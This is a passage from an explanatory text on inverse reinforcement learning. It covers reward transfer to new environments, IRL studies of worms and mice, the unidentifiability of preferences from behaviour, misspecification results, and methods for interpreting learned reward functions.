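Setting the sale value to zero makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost has to be negative to explain why firms enter so often. A subsidy of 10% of that cost is then also negative, so it acts as a tax.

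The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. Each year, landowners decide whether to plant crops. One version of the model assumed that switching land out of crops, or keeping it out, costs nothing. A second version replaced this assumption with data on land prices. If buyers pay what land is worth to them, prices reveal the value function $V$, which choices alone leave undetermined. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected the assumption based on the price data. Both versions gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. But for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the first version predicted 32% more cropland, while the second predicted a decrease half that size.

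Changes in the dynamics are usually unsafe too, as when someone swaps the rooms behind the doors. An important exception is a change in outside conditions that the agent can't influence, such as market demand. If the economist has correctly specified how these conditions enter the reward, forecasts about a more volatile market can be safe even when other costs remain unknown. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how much one can still learn about the outcome when the data don't give a single answer.

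### Planning routes to new destinations

In navigation, the environment changes with every request because travellers have different destinations. A navigation program can learn from past trips how undesirable each stretch of road is, and a planner can then look for the best route to any destination. Similarly, an off-road vehicle can learn from a person's routes how undesirable each kind of terrain is, then plan a route across a new map.

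Reward ambiguity does no harm if only the destination changes. Without discounting, potential shaping adds the same amount to every route between two places, so it doesn't affect which route is best.

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road network with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, and they trained separate models for different regions. The learned reward for each road segment depends on factors such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

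A fully soft-optimal driver weighs every possible route to the destination, which takes a lot of computation on a network this large. Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, models the driver as soft-optimal for the next few road segments and as taking the single best route after that. Looking ahead ten segments gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with standard maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest.

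They compared the learned reward with predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. With the learned reward, the share of car trips for which the program chose exactly the driver's route rose from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in fewer cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

Much of the gain came from giving each road segment its own adjustable reward. In the smaller set of cities, a reward that was just a weighted sum of road features raised the car figure from 42.7% to 45.5%, while the largest model reached 50.3%. An adjustment for one street can help with any trip along it, but not in a city the program hasn't seen. Accuracy also dropped when Barnes and colleagues used a model trained on one region in another.

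Some of these adjustments make up for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the program learned a large positive reward for it that offset the error. If someone corrected the map but kept this reward, the road would look better than it is.

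### Rewards for places the expert never went

A reward learned from only a few demonstrations can also be unhelpful in states far from those the expert visited. Maximum entropy methods only compare where the expert and the learner go, so a reward that is high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else can be enough to imitate the expert well. A learner that starts away from those paths then gets no indication of which way to go.

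Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* with a point moving on a plane. Four demonstrations led to a goal in the centre from different directions. AIRL, the adversarial method from the previous section, learned an X-shaped reward along the four paths. Their method learned a bowl-shaped reward that improved steadily towards the goal from every direction.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\psi$ those of the reward. The program first improves the policy with a step of reinforcement learning on the current reward,

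$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta, r_\psi),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. It then measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts $\psi$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\lVert \pi_{\theta'}(s) - a\rVert^2\big].$$

This is a behavioural cloning loss, but it trains the reward instead of the policy. The calculation works backwards through the reinforcement learning step to find how changing the reward would have changed the policy. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward has to be useful in the states the policy reaches, not only those the expert visited.

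Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that didn't overlap with the original ones. The policies ended at an average squared distance from the goal of 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward, compared with 0.36 for exact maximum entropy IRL and 0.53 for AIRL, whose results varied a lot between runs. With three times as much training, the AIRL average fell to 0.08. AIRL's reward was highest near the goal, so the right behaviour was nearly optimal, but policies took much longer to learn it.

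In a harder test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20-centimetre cube, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The first two columns cover new policies trained on the learned reward in the new setting, and the last two cover policies used there without further training.

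| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| 40 cm | 100 | 94 | 56 | 58 |
| 55 cm | 76 | 34 | 35 | 37 |

In the largest cube, AIRL's reward was no better than a cloned policy. The comparison also favours the rewards, because the policies that used them could be trained in the new setting and the cloned policies could not. The robot's dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the test shows how well a reward extends to new goals but not whether it would still work if the dynamics changed.

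### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Most attempts at transfer have two stages. A program first learns a reward from demonstrations in one environment, the source, and then treats that reward as correct while it plans in another, the target. Any error in the learned reward becomes an error in the program's goal in the target. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by solving for both environments at once in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

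They resolve the ambiguity of the reward with an anchor like the economists', except that it can also be a known average over several actions. With the anchor fixed, the source demonstrations determine a function $q_1$, from which one can calculate the reward. In simplified notation, $q_1$ and the target value function $q_2$ must make two errors zero:

$$b_1 = u + \gamma_1 P_1 q_1 - q_1, \qquad b_2 = M q_1 + g + \gamma_2 P_2\,\Omega(q_2) - q_2.$$

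Here $u$ comes from the expert's action probabilities and the anchor, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ average over next states. The recovered reward is $M q_1 + g$, and $\Omega$ is the soft maximum from the first section.

Suppose the program's estimate of $q_1$ is wrong by $\Delta$. The recovered reward is then wrong by $M\Delta$, and in the two-stage method this error goes straight into $b_2$. But the estimate also leaves an error in the source equation, $b_1 = -(I - \gamma_1 P_1)\Delta$, which reveals how far off it is. Near the solution, solving both equations together has the same effect as replacing $b_2$ with

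$$b_2 + M(I - \gamma_1 P_1)^{-1} b_1.$$

The added term equals $-M\Delta$, so the two errors cancel. This removes only the errors that come from solving the source equation imperfectly. Errors from estimating $P_1$ with too little data from the source environment remain, as do any errors in estimating the target's dynamics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the joint method won't always do better, because it has to solve a larger problem.

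The joint method was tested in a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, in the weight given to later rewards and in how randomly the agent should act. The tests used 25,000 simulated episodes from the target and as few as 2,500 from the source. With the least source data and the least random target policy, the joint method reduced the squared error in $q_2$ from 5.41 to 3.17, and the error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7.

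The resulting treatment decisions hardly improved, with their shortfall from the best possible policy falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends on how actions compare within a state, so a large error in a state's value does little damage if it affects all the actions alike. The joint method is therefore more useful for predicting how well patients would do than for choosing their treatment, at least in this simulator. A variant of the joint method estimated the reward much less accurately than the two-stage method, with a squared error of 18.6 against 5.6, but predicted outcomes in the target about as well as the main joint method.

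The theory also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and that the anchor is correct. In the experiment, the anchor was the choice to give no treatment. With real doctors, someone would have to know how good it is to leave a patient untreated in each state, and a wrong answer would affect both methods.

### Training one policy across many environments

A learner may not need a reward if it can watch the expert in enough different environments. The clone in the two-door example failed after the swap because it had only seen one layout and its policy didn't take the layout into account. Suppose the policy's input includes which room is behind each door, and the demonstrations cover both layouts. If the expert prefers room R, the clone learns to go to room R whichever door it is behind.

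These demonstrations would also have been enough to determine the reward, since two suitably different layouts identify it. So a policy trained across environments still needs varied demonstrations, but it avoids planning in the new environment, which requires either knowing the dynamics or having a chance to practise.

This approach had limits on the robot arm, even though the cloned policy had learned from many goals. Its success rate was 86% when the new goals were mostly in the same region, but fell to 35% as the region grew. The simulations by Villin and colleagues in the previous section are a fairer comparison, because the dynamics changed too and both kinds of learner had the same number of demonstrations. In those simulations, a single policy came close to IRL only when the training environments differed from each other about equally.

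Nobody could have trained a policy on different school subsidies in Mexico, because there hadn't been any. In Todd and Wolpin's one-child illustration, a policy that took the child's wage as an input could have forecast a subsidy's effect, but only if someone knew to subtract the subsidy from the wage, and that knowledge comes from the model of what families want.

For Google Maps, the choice to learn a reward rather than a policy depended partly on storage and computation. A policy stored as a table would need separate action probabilities for every destination, so its size would grow with the square of the number of road segments. A neural network could be smaller, but Barnes and colleagues point out that the program would have to run it at every step of every requested route. With a learned reward, the program can calculate and store a number for each road segment once, then use a fast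 search algorithm when a request comes in.

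## Does a learned reward explain why the expert acted?

The model in the previous section correctly forecast a firm's response to a subsidy even though its estimates of the firm's costs were wrong. A learned reward can therefore be good enough for forecasting without matching what the expert is trying to achieve. Biologists and psychologists often want to know what the expert is trying to achieve, and according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell suggested using IRL for this purpose when he introduced it.

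### Acting as if, and having a motive

A researcher who fits a reward to behaviour might be claiming that the expert behaves as if it were maximising this reward, or that the expert has this motive, meaning that something in the expert tracks the rewarded quantity and produces the behaviour because of it. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it. A reward for being close to 20°C reproduces this behaviour perfectly, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the thermostat likes warm rooms.

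A good fit is weak evidence even that the expert acts "as if" maximising the learned reward, because a reward that just restates what the expert does can fit perfectly. The "as if" claim is informative only if the researcher restricts the reward before fitting it and the fitted reward then predicts behaviour that wasn't used in the fitting.

The claim about motives needs different evidence. If a mouse runs to a water port because it is thirsty, it should lose interest after a drink, and it should take a new route if someone moves the port. A mouse that has only formed a habit of turning left at the third junction would do neither. Researchers can also study the animal's brain directly, for example by removing the neurons that the explanation depends on. These tests are most informative when a rival explanation predicts a different result.

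### Worms on a temperature gradient

In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms raised with plenty of food at a certain temperature later move towards it, while worms that went hungry at that temperature move away from it. A worm can't see the temperature of its surroundings and doesn't know where it is, so it was unclear how worms find their way.

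The researchers raised worms at 20°C and put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was colder at one end than the other. They used three ranges of temperature, 14–20°C, 17–23°C and 20–26°C, and tracked each worm for an hour. In their model, the worm's state consists of the temperature $T$ and how fast it is changing, $dT$. The worm earns a reward that depends on its state, and pays a cost for departing from its passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe how it would drift onwards if it made no effort to steer. The best policy is then

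$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto p(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')},$$

where $v$ is the value function. They searched for the $v$ that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring states. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, the penalty reduced the squared error by 88.1%. The reward follows from

$$r(s) = v(s) - \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')}.$$

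Adding a constant to $v$ doesn't change $r$, so this model avoids the ambiguity that potential shaping normally causes. This relies on the assumptions that the reward depends only on the state and that effort is penalized exactly as in the model.

For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured rising temperatures below 20°C and falling ones above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, whatever the temperature. Starved worms did this too but avoided 20°C, and they seemed to respond only to the temperature itself, not to how it was changing.

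Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results in three ways. A model with both $T$ and $dT$ predicted the movements of fed worms in held-out data better than one with $T$ alone ($p = 0.0002$). Simulated worms that followed the inferred strategy gathered around 20°C, as real ones do. The researchers also made 1,000 artificial records by shuffling the worms' temperature histories in a way that kept their rhythm. Both patterns in the fed worms' strategy were unlikely to arise by chance in these records ($p < 0.001$ for each). This last test rules out only the weak alternative that the worms had no strategy.

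The experiments on neurons are more persuasive because the model matched what physiologists had found by other means. Earlier work had shown that neurons called AFD respond to changes in temperature. When the researchers bred worms without them, the worms moved inefficiently toward the cold, and the part of the inferred strategy that depended on $dT$ disappeared. Worms without AWC neurons, which also sense temperature, behaved normally.

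This is good evidence about what information the worms use to steer, but much weaker evidence that they want to be at 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the fed worms to a proportional-derivative controller, which corrects its course based on how far it is from a target and how fast that distance is changing. Engineers build such controllers without giving them any reward. The researchers also hypothesize that moving along lines of constant temperature lets worms explore for other food. Their results apply only to gentle changes of direction, because the data contained too few sharp turns for the method to capture.

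### Mice whose goals change

Researchers have also used IRL to study flocks of pigeons and the migration routes of shearwaters. These studies assumed that an animal's reward stays the same over time, which is doubtful for a thirsty animal that loses interest in water after drinking.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary over time. They used recordings of two groups of ten mice, which explored a dark maze with 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours. One group had been short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one passage. The other group had had enough water, and there was no port in its maze. The reward in the model is a mixture of a few "goal maps":

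$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Each map $u_k$ gives every place in the maze a fixed reward, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ determines how much that map matters at time $t$. The weights can change only gradually. Without these restrictions, the model could have a separate reward for every place at every moment, and it could fit any behavior.

The first test of the method used simulated animals in a grid of 25 squares. Over 50 steps, the animals' reward shifted from a water square to a home square. The method recovered both maps and their changing weights. But a model with three maps predicted new runs as well as one with two, so the predictions alone could not show how many goals the animals had.

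For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the maze entrance, where the mice had their home. For the other mice, it found a map that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore". The researchers chose the maps' names themselves. "Water" is a safe interpretation, since the mice were thirsty and the reward was at the port. "Explore" is less certain, because a reward spread over many places could also fit a mouse that is restless or looking for a way out. The two groups also differed in both their thirst and whether the maze had water, so comparing them can't separate the two influences. A more direct test would be to let a thirsty mouse drink before it enters the maze and see whether the weight on the water map falls.

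Other researchers think that animals switch between goals instead of gradually changing the balance between them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) divides an animal's path into segments, each with its own reward, and reports that sudden switches describe the data better than smooth changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds memory to this approach in a model called SWIRL. In this model, the animal is always in a hidden mode $z$, such as looking for water or going home. The probability of the next mode, $P(z' \mid z, s)$, depends on the animal's current mode $z$ and location $s$. The reward within a mode can depend on the last few places the animal visited as well as its current one.

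The SWIRL paper illustrates the first kind of memory with a mouse that has just had a drink. If the mouse is still near the water port, it will probably do something else next. If it is far away, some time has probably passed, so it may be thirsty again. The mouse's location therefore also stands in for its thirst, which the model has no measurement of. On one simulated and two real datasets, SWIRL did better than models without memory. Some of those models are special cases of SWIRL, so SWIRL can fit any behaviour that they can.

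*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) replaces the fixed stretch of memory with a small recurrent network, which computes the probability of each goal from everything the animal has done so far. More flexible models generally describe behaviour better, but the added flexibility also makes it easier to find some set of goals that fits. An animal that changes direction may have changed its goal, or it may have kept the same goal and learned something new about the maze.

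### Comparing a learned reward with something else

One way to guard against this is to test the method on agents whose reward is known. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a simulated grid and lunar lander before turning to mice in a maze and mice moving freely. Such simulations can show that a method finds the right reward when the agent has one and plans as the method assumes, but they can't show whether a mouse meets those conditions.

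*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares inferred rewards with brain measurements in mice. The mice wandered around an arena with no explicit rewards while researchers recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. The method used only the mice's behaviour to infer a range of possible rewards for each situation, instead of a single number. The average inferred reward correlated with the average dopamine signal at about 0.3, and the spread of the rewards also resembled the spread of the signal.

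This kind of evidence could support a claim about motives, because the dopamine recordings were not used to fit the reward. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. It is also unclear how strong the correlation should be if the inferred reward is right. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. That difference can be zero even for a large reward, if the animal fully expected it.

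### How people work out each other's goals

People infer motives from behaviour all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that they do it by something close to IRL. An observer assumes that people act fairly sensibly to get what they want, and asks which goal would make the observed actions likely. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

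In the two-door example, suppose a person who wants what is in room R takes the right door 73.1% of the time, and a person who wants what is in room L takes it 26.9% of the time. An observer who starts out undecided should be 73.1% sure that the person wants what is in room R after seeing them take the right door once, and about 95% sure after seeing them take it three times in a row.

An earlier paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), applied this idea to simple animated figures. The model inferred a figure's goal and used it to predict what the figure would do in a new situation or when its surroundings changed. It also accounted for several kinds of inference that people make. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, the same researchers compared several versions of the model with people's judgements in two experiments. In one, people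 judged a figure's goal while the figure was still moving, and in the other they judged afterwards what its goal had been.

A close match in such experiments suggests that, when people attribute goals, they start from the assumption that others plan sensibly. It doesn't show that the goals they attribute are correct, since people readily see goals in animated figures, which have none.

### Opposite rewards, same behaviour

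In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the expert is. They divide the expert into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all of the expert's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

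Suppose the expert always goes right, into room R. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | Room R is worth 1, room L is worth 0 | Right |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | Room R is worth −1, room L is worth 0 | Right |
| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward is | Both rooms are worth 0 | Right |

The choice between these explanations matters to anyone who wants to help the expert. A competent robot would take the expert to room R if it adopted the first reward and to room L if it adopted the second.

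The same construction works for any expert. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and the planner $-p$, which responds to each reward as $p$ would to its negative. An indifferent planner, which outputs the expert's policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, fits with any reward. So behaviour alone places no limit on what the reward could be. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a learner chooses knowing only the behaviour, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could lose.

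Watching the expert in more environments resolved the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. After someone swaps the two rooms, an expert who wants to be in room R goes left. The anti-rational expert also goes left, because room R is still the worst option by its own standards. The indifferent planner can include "go left after a swap" in its list of instructions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

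Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails too. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument has two steps. First, anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. Second, anyone who has the policy can get the indifferent explanation with another short program: "output this policy, and set the reward to zero". Putting the steps together,

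$$K(\text{indifferent planner},\, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every planner and reward that fit, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. No explanation can be much simpler than the indifferent one. The same is true of a planner that greedily takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does. The anti-rational explanation costs only two minus signs more than the rational one, so simplicity can't tell a reward from its opposite.

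They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than these. It would have to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's view of what is rational can change during a conversation. So a description of the "true" reward and planner would contain many details that the behaviour alone doesn't determine.

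This last part is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the whole argument depends on the choice of programming language. The intended explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. The result about opposite rewards is harder to avoid by changing the language, since it requires only that a minus sign add little to a program's length.

An anti-rational creature that wanted food would starve, which is a good reason to reject the explanation. But this reasoning relies on knowledge about how creatures come to have their wants, which the observer didn't get from the expert's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because they concern what counts as a sensible reward or a reasonable way to pursue it. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.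 One such assumption, used in Baker and colleagues' models, is that agents plan sensibly.

### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless?

In practice, researchers assume a planner in advance, usually a rational or soft-optimal one. No person plans exactly like that, so the assumption is always somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which of these errors affect the result. They consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes one planner while the expert uses another. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

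Assuming that the expert is strictly optimal allows for no error. Two alternatives allow for some randomness, and they are easy to confuse. Both use the exponential formula from the first section, but with different values. A Boltzmann-rational expert calculates the value as though it would act optimally from then on. The soft-optimal expert of the earlier sections takes its own later randomness into account and treats having many options as good in itself.

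An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, even if the expert doesn't follow the exponential formula. But to get the full ranking of policies right, an observer who assumes either Boltzmann rationality or soft-optimality can be wrong only about the temperature, which sets how random the expert's choices are overall.

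If the expert's temperature is constant, an error in it only rescales the reward, as the section on identifiability explained. This is harmless unless someone wants to compare the reward with a sum of money. But an expert whose temperature varies, choosing carefully in the morning and carelessly at night, will seem to care less about the decisions made at night.

Confusing the two random planners can reverse a preference. Suppose room L contains one book and room R contains ten, and a visitor reads one book. Each book in room R is worth 1 more to the expert than the book in room L. A Boltzmann-rational expert goes right 73.1% of the time. Now an observer assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, so that having ten equally good options adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the value of room R. If $x$ is the value of a book in room R compared with the one in room L, the observer solves

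$$2.3 + x = 1$$

and gets $x = -1.3$. The observer concludes that the expert finds the books in room R worse and goes there for the choice.

### Small errors, large consequences

None of the usual planners tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. It proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, except in environments where actions make no difference. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the dynamics would probably still give a nearly correct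 ranking of policies.

The hallway shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward for a room comes one step after the reward for its door, and the expert's discount factor is 0.99. The expert likes the right door, which is worth 1 more than the left, and doesn't care about the rooms. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 1 could infer that the right door is worth 999 less than the left and room R is worth 1,000 more than room L. This fits perfectly, since $-999 + 1{,}000 = 1$. But with the expert's real discount factor, the advantage of going right would be

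$$-999 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = -9,$$

so a planner using the inferred reward would almost always go left.

This is a worst case, and a method that penalises large rewards would never produce such numbers. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. Their theorem rules out the guarantee but doesn't show how often such errors happen.

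They also proved that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the reward. If the expert goes right 50.1% of the time, the best explanation is a slight preference for going right, but at 49.9% it is a slight preference for going left. Any finite set of demonstrations contains errors of this size. The theorem still applies if the reward must have a minimum size, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of amounts that cancel out, leaving the expert with barely any preference.

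### When a false belief looks like a strange desire

An error about the dynamics often means that the observer and the expert have different beliefs about the world. Suppose someone swaps the rooms behind the two doors and tells the observer but not the people who use the hallway. The observer then watches many people, each on their first visit after the swap. They all prefer room R to room L by 1 and don't care which door they use. They still think room R is on the right, so 73.1% of them go right and end up in room L.

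An observer who assumes that the people know about the swap will conclude that they prefer room L by 1, which is the opposite of the truth. The calculation is correct and the reward fits the choices perfectly, but the observer has mistaken the hallway's actual dynamics for the dynamics people believe it has.

Skalse and Abate give a similar example in which an agent moves around a grid and may or may not slip. The expert dislikes stepping straight to the right (reward −1) but likes stepping diagonally to the right (reward 2). The expert wrongly believes that the floor is slippery, so that trying to go right leads straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. The expert therefore expects a reward of $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$ from trying to go right, and does so. An observer who knows that the floor isn't slippery sees the expert keep stepping straight to the right and infers that the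 expert enjoys it.

People can also be wrong about which options they have. Someone who believes the left door is locked will always go right, whichever room they prefer. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that inference can fail catastrophically when the observer is wrong about the options the expert was choosing from.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to these arguments is to model known biases. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people's preferences often shift as a reward gets closer. Owain Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for these shifts and infers a person's biases and preferences together. Other researchers have modelled people who avoid risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work and cites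 an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of the expert can lead to large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, although no model will include every bias.

A program could also learn the planner from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from behaviour alone runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Their result means that some assumption is needed, but it could be much weaker than perfect rationality. One approach Shah and colleagues consider promising is to start with a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the expert's systematic mistakes.

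Different kinds of data can also help. In the hallway, the observer could tell people about the swap. If most of them then go left, they had a false belief, and if they keep going right, they may prefer room L. This works if telling people changes what they believe but not what they want, which the observer has to assume.

Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss looking at how the expert reaches a decision. In their example, two opposite motives lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably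 win.

If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. But the programmer would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. If Alice were human, someone would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents the cards, Bob's confidence and her chances of winning.

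## Can people read a learned reward function?

Suppose an IRL program finds exactly the reward that an expert pursues, but represents it as a neural network with a million weights. People can use the network to compute the reward for any situation, but still may not know what it rewards. Readability is therefore separate from correctness, and a reward function that people can read may still be wrong.

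An engineer could instead train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, give reasons not to rely on this. Training can be expensive, and if the policy behaves badly, the engineer can't tell whether the reward or the training is at fault. The engineer also can't test a policy under all the dynamics in which the reward might later be used.

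The reward may also be easier to understand than the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns, but knows where the trip will end. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference between reward and policy to grow as machines become more capable, because the machines' methods will get more complicated faster than people's goals do.

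### Weights on named features

A reward is easiest to read when it is a weighted sum of named features, such as Abbeel and Ng's reward for driving. Even then, the size of each weight depends on its feature's units. A weight of −1 per kilometre means the same as −0.001 per metre, so a reader can compare weights only if the features are on a common scale.

Features that occur together are a bigger problem. Michaud and colleagues describe a learner that watches a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the learner assigns a positive reward to braking when the light is on, even though the light isn't why the driver brakes. If two features always have the same value in the demonstrations, their weights are as hard to separate as the rewards for the door and the room in the two-door example. To interpret the weights, a reader also needs to know which features varied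 independently.

Potential shaping can also mislead a reader. The shaped reward described earlier makes the cyclist seem to enjoy riding in a particular direction, although the original reward gives every move the same penalty.

### Testing a neural reward with altered inputs

A neural reward has no named weights to read, so Michaud and colleagues studied how its output changes with its input. One of their tools, a saliency map, shows how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how the reward changes. They then tested their guesses with counterfactual inputs, which are handmade images that might never occur in the environment.

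Instead of using IRL, they trained each network directly on the true reward, which should give a more accurate result than learning from human behaviour. In one environment, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 if the agent covered the goal after its move, and 0 otherwise. Calculating this requires comparing the image before the move, which shows the goal, with the image after it. But the saliency maps showed that the network mostly ignored the first image.

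Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. This works in the original environment because the agent hides the goal by covering it. When they removed the goal from the image, the network gave a reward of about 1. When they showed two goals and the agent covered one of them, the network gave about 0, and with many goals the output was negative.

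In an environment with two goals, policies trained on the wrong reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because covering a goal earned more than not covering one. The wrong reward would fail if the agent could reach an object that made all the goals disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy reward still scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the corresponding scores were 712 and 1,746. A saliency map can therefore show what a reward responds to without showing whether a policy trained on it will behave well. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), similarly recommends using saliency maps of game-playing agents to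 explore possible explanations rather than to establish them.

### Searching for a simpler equivalent

General tools for neural networks treat every change in output as important, even though potential shaping can change a reward a great deal without affecting the best behaviour. Jenner and Gleave make use of this. Before showing a reward to anyone, they search its shaped versions for one that is easier to read:

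1. Take the learned reward $r(s,a,s')$, which can depend on the next state $s'$ as well as the current state and action. The program only needs to be able to evaluate it.
2. Consider all its shaped versions, $r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.
3. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards. One option is the average of $|r'|$ or $\log(1+|r'|)$, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones.
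4. Adjust the potential $\Phi$ by gradient descent to reduce this cost, then plot the resulting reward.

In the two-door example, suppose a program has learned the rewards in the first column below. These rewards make the agent seem to like entering both rooms and dislike leaving them. If we set the potential of room L to −3 and room R to −5, and keep the potentials of the hallway and the end of the episode at zero, we get the rewards in the second column.

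| Step | Learned reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter room L | 3 | 0 |
| Leave room L | −3 | 0 |
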